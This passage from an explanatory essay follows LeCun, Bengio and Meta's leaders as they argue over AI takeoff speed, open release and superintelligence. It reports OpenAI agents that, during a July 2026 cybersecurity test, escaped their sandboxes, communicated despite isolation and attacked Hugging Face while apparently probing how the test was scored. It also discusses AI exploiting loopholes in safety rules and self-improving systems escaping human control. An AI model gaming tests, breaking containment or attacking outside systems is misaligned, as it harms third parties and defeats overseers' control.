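In response to the claim that human-level AI is decades away, Bengio conceded that closing the gaps might take new breakthroughs, and that the chatbots of 2024 reasoned and planned worse than people. But AlphaGo already planned better than people within the rules of Go, so he thought the missing step might be to combine its planning with GPT-4's knowledge. Most AI researchers, himself included, had also thought that abilities like ChatGPT's were decades away. Because laws and treaties can take decades, he thought governments should start before anyone knew when human-level AI would arrive. His guess about the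 missing step has held up well in mathematics, where the systems of 2026 work somewhat like this.

LeCun's list of missing abilities matters less if AI doesn't need all of them. Bengio argued that it would be enough for AI to match the best human AI researchers. A company that had trained one such system could run hundreds of thousands of copies day and night, just as a single GPT-4 served millions of people. The copies would build better AI, which would speed up the work again, and AI might go from human level to superintelligence "in a matter of months". Robots might lag at first, but an AI with a roboticist's skills could work on improving them.

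LeCun expects good AI systems to outnumber and defeat bad ones. Bengio answered that the outcome depends on whether attack is easier than defence. His example was a biological weapon, which an attacker can develop in secret and release all at once, leaving defenders to find a cure. Armies rarely use such weapons, mainly because the disease might infect their own side, but a rogue AI would not face that risk. He also doubted that a well-meaning owner guarantees a well-behaved AI, which is a version of Byrnes's objection.

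LeCun also trusts companies to build safe systems because they have every reason to. Bengio cited fossil fuel companies and the drug thalidomide as cases where profit had conflicted with safety. His better argument was that when people give a capable AI a goal that conflicts with a safety rule, it will look for a reading of the rule that permits the goal, as a clever legal team does with a tax code. The problem doesn't arise if the AI can easily reach the goal under every reading of the rule. Legislators close tax loopholes after they are found, but Bengio doubted that people would get many chances to do the same with a superintelligence.

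LeCun's guardrails are mathematical terms, so they avoid the ambiguity of ordinary language, but a precise term can still leave out something its designers cared about.

The two men also disagree about open source, meaning the free release of a model's code and trained parameters. LeCun defended it at the Munk Debate. Bengio thought it probably did more good than harm with the models of 2024, but warned that developers can't repair a model once other people have copies. This is especially awkward for LeCun, who expects engineers to make AI safe by correcting its faults.

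### The panel in London

On 6 November 2025, LeCun and Bengio shared a stage at a Financial Times event with four other winners of that year's Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering. LeCun again said that LLMs would not become human-level AI. Bengio objected to the term "LLM", saying that systems which work through a series of steps on a computer to achieve something are no longer just language models, even if their training starts that way.

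The moderator then asked how long human-level AI would take. LeCun repeated that it wouldn't be an event. Bengio answered that the length of the tasks AI could plan had grown exponentially for six years. If the trend continued, AI would reach roughly the level of an employee in about five years. He stressed that this covered one category of engineering tasks and that he was not predicting it would happen. (The transcript in The Singju Post has these two answers under the wrong names, to judge by what both men have said elsewhere.)

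Researchers usually measure a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it. If the length that AI can manage doubles every seven months, it will double between eight and nine times in five years, growing from two hours to about 760, or more than four months of full-time work. That growth includes no sudden jump, so Bengio's evidence is compatible with LeCun's "not an event", and the two disagreed about how fast the growth is.

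Bengio then said it might get steeper because many companies want AI to do AI research, which he thought could "unlock many other things". The moderator closed the session after his answer, and LeCun did not get to reply.

### AI that does AI research

Whether recursive self-improvement leads to a hard takeoff depends on how long each improvement takes compared with the one before. AI systems that do research speed up the work, but the easier ideas tend to get used up first, which slows it down. Suppose superintelligence is ten improvements away and the first takes a year.

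| Time for each improvement | Fifth improvement | Tenth improvement | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 18 months | 28 months | 16 years |
| Same as the last | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 10% shorter than the last | 8 months | 5 months | 6½ years |
| Half as long as the last | 3 weeks | 17 hours | 2 years |

The last row shows a hard takeoff, but only two improvements come in the first 18 months, and the other eight come in the next six months. An engineer who judged the pace by the first year would see nothing alarming.

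Experiments could prevent this, because AI researchers still have to wait for results. If every improvement needs a three-month training run, the time in the last row rises from two years to three and a half, and improvements arrive no faster than one a quarter. That might be enough time to notice a serious fault, but not necessarily to fix it.

The best public evidence on how far this has gone comes from OpenAI. The company announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimated that in October agents completed without help 46% of the tasks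 that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

A doubled success rate doesn't mean that research went twice as fast, because people still have to do whatever the agents can't, and that work limits the overall pace. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex code for running models. OpenAI expected overall progress to be slower than its measurements of coding and experiments suggested, because research has many possible bottlenecks. Its staff still choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue. According to Udinmwen, some researchers were also using up to $23,000 worth of agent work a day. A company that wanted Bengio's hundreds of thousands of AI researchers would have to find the chips to run them, and would need many of the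 same chips for their experiments.

The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the trend. That gain equals about four months of progress at the usual rate, so this was a good release but not a takeoff. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it by 17 November, which fits LeCun's claim that nobody stays far ahead for long.

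In a jump, by contrast, the index might gain a year's worth of points in three months, then another year's worth in one month, with each new model doing more of the work on the next. On OpenAI's measure, the rate for two-to-four-hour tasks can only slightly more than double before it reaches 100%, so it would soon stop being informative. A more useful sign would be how quickly agents moved from tasks that take hours to tasks that take weeks, and then to choosing their own tasks.

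Nobody has reported anything like this so far, but the measurements are also getting worse. In November, METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". LeCun's plan relies on engineers responding to what they see, so it works less well if they can't tell how capable their systems have become.

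LeCun's usual arguments don't address recursive self-improvement. To defend "utterly impossible", he would have to show that the time per improvement can't keep shrinking. The bottlenecks that OpenAI describes would be his best evidence, but they support only the weaker claim that a takeoff within months is not under way now.

### The July 2026 break-in

LeCun's most recent answer to people who worry about AI concerns the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a cybersecurity test. He blamed the leaky sandboxes and told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Similarly, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, held OpenAI's management responsible, and one of OpenAI's own safety researchers named poor security as a main reason why AI might do great harm.

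LeCun was much harsher about the people who draw larger conclusions, though his criticisms of them don't address why the agents attacked Hugging Face. He called Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "completely deluded", and accused many AI safety workers of having an agenda. He thinks Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman terrify the public and badly damage their own industry when they warn that AI could kill everyone.

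METR investigated that question in August. It found that agents OpenAI had meant to keep isolated were communicating with one another, and that many had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's statement that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked. OpenAI had asked them to do well on a test, and they looked for a way to do so that it had not intended, much as Bengio's essay had described with G and S.

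LeCun is right that a better sandbox would have stopped the agents from escaping, but the sandbox's weakness doesn't explain why they tried. OpenAI can now build a stronger one, though it will have to contain agents that are better at finding holes than the ones that escaped in July.

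## Meta's "personal superintelligence" and its break with LeCun, 2024 to 2026

LeCun did not speak for Meta on superintelligence, even while he worked there. In 2024 and 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, also thought a sudden jump was unlikely, but he was less certain than LeCun and had a different reason. By August 2026, Zuckerberg was writing about what to do if a self-improving AI threatened to overtake everyone else.

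In January 2024, Zuckerberg made AGI one of Meta's central goals. When TIME asked LeCun about this the same month, he said he hated the term "AGI" and had lost the battle over it. He preferred to say that FAIR, Meta's long-standing research group, was working towards human-level intelligence.

Zuckerberg and LeCun also disagreed about how to reach human-level intelligence. In April 2024, Zuckerberg explained his goal in *Mark Zuckerberg*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said Meta had found that even a customer-service assistant has to work out, over several exchanges, what the customer wants, so a company whose AI couldn't reason well would end up with worse products. He was training ever larger versions of Llama, Meta's family of LLMs, and thought it worth spending tens of billions of dollars, perhaps over 100 billion, on the chance that they would keep improving. LeCun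 had just told TIME that LLMs were not a path to human-level intelligence.

### Energy as a brake

Zuckerberg sounded more like LeCun on the speed of AI progress. He told Patel that there was no single threshold of intelligence, because people have different skills, and that AI would gain abilities one after another. He thought physical constraints made it unlikely that AI would go from somewhat intelligent to extremely intelligent overnight, as some people feared. He expected people to "have time to acclimate a bit".

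Zuckerberg stressed electricity more than any other constraint. Many data centres then drew 50 to 100 megawatts and a big one perhaps 150, and he said nobody had built one that drew a gigawatt, about the output of a sizeable nuclear power plant. Building one requires permits, power stations and transmission lines, which take years however good the company's software is. Patel asked whether a model could keep getting smarter by training on its own best answers. Zuckerberg said it could, within the limits of its design and the available chips and energy, but he did not think "the runaway case" was particularly likely.

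A year later, in April 2025, Zuckerberg had moved closer to the fast-takeoff view. In a second interview, Patel described to him the intelligence explosion that many AI laboratories expect, in which millions of automated engineers repeat the progress from Llama 1 to Llama 4 in weeks or months. Zuckerberg found this "pretty compelling" and said Meta was building its own coding and research agents to speed up work on Llama. He still disagreed with the fast-takeoff view, arguing that a company has to wait for new chips, a building, permits and power.

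He also gave an example from Meta's advertising team, which had tried to automate its ad-ranking experiments with software that would study every past experiment and propose new ones. But the team already had more good ideas than it could test, since each test needs computing power and hundreds of thousands or sometimes millions of users. Extra ideas would help only if they were better than the best human ones.

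This is good evidence about advertising, but a lot of AI research needs only chips, not a million users. The energy argument is also incomplete. A power shortage limits how many chips a company can run, but a better algorithm can get more out of the chips it already has. The limit also loosens as companies build more infrastructure. Meta's AI infrastructure was passing five gigawatts by October 2026, according to *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026). That seems to be a company-wide total, so it isn't directly comparable with the single gigawatt site Zuckerberg had in mind. Even so, an AI that discovered a much better algorithm now would have far more hardware to use it on than in 2024.

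### A new laboratory and a letter

In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI. Scale's head, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer and took charge of a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In *A 44-minute call and a memo*, Witman (2026) writes that the idea for the organisation grew out of a 44-minute phone call between Wang and Zuckerberg. Meta's finance chief warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Apple, offering some of them hundreds of millions of dollars.

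Mark Zuckerberg set out Meta's aims in *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of 30 July 2025. He wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses" of its AI systems improving themselves, that the improvement was "slow for now, but undeniable", and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He gave no example or measurement of this improvement, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the systems were doing research or just helping engineers work faster.

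He gave no date for superintelligence, but he wrote that the rest of the decade would probably determine whether it became a tool for individuals or a force that replaced large parts of society. He was forecasting when people will settle its direction, which doesn't strictly require superintelligence to exist by 2030.

Most of the letter concerns who will direct superintelligence. Zuckerberg wrote that others in the industry wanted to direct it centrally towards automating all valuable work, leaving humanity to live on "a dole of its output". He didn't name them, and they would probably describe their plans differently. He said Meta would instead give each person an assistant, perhaps in a pair of glasses, that knew them well and helped them pursue their own aims.

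Zuckerberg wrote little about the speed of self-improvement beyond calling it "slow for now". He did not promise that it would stay slow, and he left out the limits on its speed that he had described to Patel three months earlier.

### LeCun and the letter

LeCun would have agreed with little of this. Zuckerberg named no technical method in the letter, but the research agents he had described to Patel were meant to improve Llama, and LeCun considers LLMs a dead end. Zuckerberg thought superintelligence was in sight, while LeCun had said in 2024 that even human-level AI was at least a decade away. They came closest to agreeing on speed, since both thought progress was slow at the time, but only LeCun has a theory of why it should remain slow.

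LeCun and Zuckerberg had both supported open release. LeCun told TIME that Meta should probably go on releasing its models even as they approached human level. He expected people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants, and he thought a single West Coast company should not control these assistants, just as it should not write Wikipedia. He also argued that open release speeds up progress for everyone, so that "the bad guys always trail behind". Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that open source was necessary for a positive AI future, as Nolan (2025) recalls in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to*. But in the 2025 letter, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

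The change in Meta's position was smaller than it looked. SiliconANGLE's *Zuckerberg outlines Meta’s vision for AI superintelligence* (2025) took the letter to mean that Zuckerberg would keep superintelligence proprietary, which goes beyond what he wrote. He had already told Patel in 2024 that Meta would not release a model if doing so seemed irresponsible. Llama had never been fully open either, because its licence ruled out some uses, such as critical infrastructure, and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to make a separate agreement with Meta.

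LeCun told TIME that the models of the time were safe to release because they couldn't invent new things, but that future systems were "a different story". AI has since invented a great deal in mathematics, so that reason no longer holds. His worry about dependence on one company still applies, including to Meta. If Meta runs everyone's assistant and doesn't release the model, people can direct their superintelligence only as far as Meta lets them.

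### LeCun leaves

In November 2025, LeCun told Zuckerberg that he was leaving Meta after 12 years. At a conference in Paris in July 2026, he said he had left because he still thought LLMs would not lead to real intelligence and wanted to build world models instead (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, reportedly raised $1 billion in its seed round, the first stage of outside investment. That is a very large sum for a new company, but Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly because of AI, which works out to $1 billion in less than three days. Meta's researchers kept developing world models for robots without him, but the company's main bet was Muse, the model family from Wang's laboratory. Zuckerberg told Cheeky Pint that he had committed $100 billion or more before seeing whether the models worked.

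### The balance-of-power plan

On 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg published Meta's 6,500-word essay *The Future is for Everyone*. In *Zuckerberg* (2026), he told Axios that he worried more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others were discussing. Meta also released the weights (the trained parameters) of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer, and promised to do the same for a version of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether each release met them.

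Zuckerberg mainly argues that safety comes from a balance of power. In his example, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He made the same argument about hacking, saying that a widely available superintelligence would help repair every system. This is close to LeCun's view that good AI will police bad AI. Zuckerberg likewise wrote that rivals copy innovations within months.

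Near the end, however, he described how the balance could fail. Once AI systems can improve themselves, a laboratory that doesn't give them substantial computing power will fall behind. Such a system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. At that ratio, it could outweigh everyone else combined while running on just under 1% of the world's chips.

He answers that people must direct "the significant majority" of intelligence. He gave no percentage, so suppose people direct 80% of the chips and self-improving systems get the other 20%. Each number in the middle columns is one side's chips multiplied by how efficiently that side uses them.

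| Situation | People | Self-improving systems | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the same software | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Only the systems have a 100-fold improvement | 80 | 2,000 | 4% |
| Both have the 100-fold improvement | 8,000 | 2,000 | 80% |
| Both have a tenfold improvement, and the systems have found another | 800 | 2,000 | 29% |

A majority of the chips therefore guarantees a majority of the intelligence only if improvements spread quickly enough. Suppose people's assistants get each tenfold improvement three months after the systems find it. If a new improvement arrives every two years, people are in the minority for three months out of every 24. If one arrives every two months, people are always one or two improvements behind and never regain their majority. The plan therefore depends on gradual progress, as LeCun's does.

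Zuckerberg's best reply is that secrecy would make this worse. A laboratory that keeps its strongest models to itself creates the gap in the table's second row, and outsiders can't check what those models are doing. Companies also have a commercial reason to pass efficiency gains on to customers, since that makes the service cheaper to run. These are good arguments against hoarding, but they don't show that the improvements would arrive more slowly.

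A fair distribution would also do little against a harm that nobody can undo. In *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a Platformer columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic objected that Zuckerberg had turned safety into a question of who holds power, when the more basic question is whether anyone can control the systems. The columnist found no explanation in Zuckerberg's essay of how the plan would handle an engineered pandemic or a catastrophic cyberattack. In court, the other side's lawyer can respond before the verdict, but doctors can't respond to a new virus until it has already infected people.

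Zuckerberg had partly conceded this in 2024. When Patel pointed out that biological weapons might not work like software security, he replied that he didn't know that everything worked that way. In the essay, he proposed changing strategy if harmful examples began to appear, which would not help if the first example were a catastrophe. He also proposed controlling the physical materials needed to make such weapons. This is a better answer, but it protects people by restricting access to those materials, whereas his plan is supposed to work by widening access.

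Zuckerberg was less convincing on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people want. He argued that people won't adopt assistants they don't trust, so once billions of people rely on them, companies will have solved alignment. But widespread use shows only that people trust a product. An assistant could earn that trust by planning birthday parties and still behave badly once it could do something more dangerous. He also wrote that letting an AI direct its own goals was not inherently harmful, provided the balance of power favoured people.

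Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about AI risk, noted that AI models had hacked other companies at least three times, and that one of those models was Meta's. He asked what made Meta think anyone could control something far more capable. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported his comments in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. Some Meta staff were also uneasy. According to Platformer, Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, had signed the July statement in which more than 1,100 AI company employees called for ways to slow development.

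### Wang's warning

On 22 November 2026, two days after the Riemann proof was announced, Wang wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving". *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Wang expected AI models to become intelligent enough to automate all AI research. He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", and thought that what people did over the next year would matter greatly.

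This is very different from LeCun's "zero concerns", and from what Zuckerberg told Patel in 2024. Wang did list specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation as remaining obstacles. In 2025 Zuckerberg had described experimentation as a bottleneck in Meta's advertising team to explain why progress would take time, whereas Wang mentioned it while warning how close superintelligence was.

After an outcry from commentators on the left and right, Wang added that this path was not inevitable. He pointed out that Meta had delayed the launch of its Muse model for months, and that Zuckerberg wanted most computing power to go to serving customers rather than to AI that improves itself. The delay is in some tension with the August essay, in which Zuckerberg warned that a policy slowing American releases by even one month could put the country's lead at risk.

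Wang also called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to build it safely. Zuckerberg had come close to treating it as inevitable in a Wall Street Journal article quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*. He wrote that the defining question was who would have access to superintelligence, not whether it would exist.
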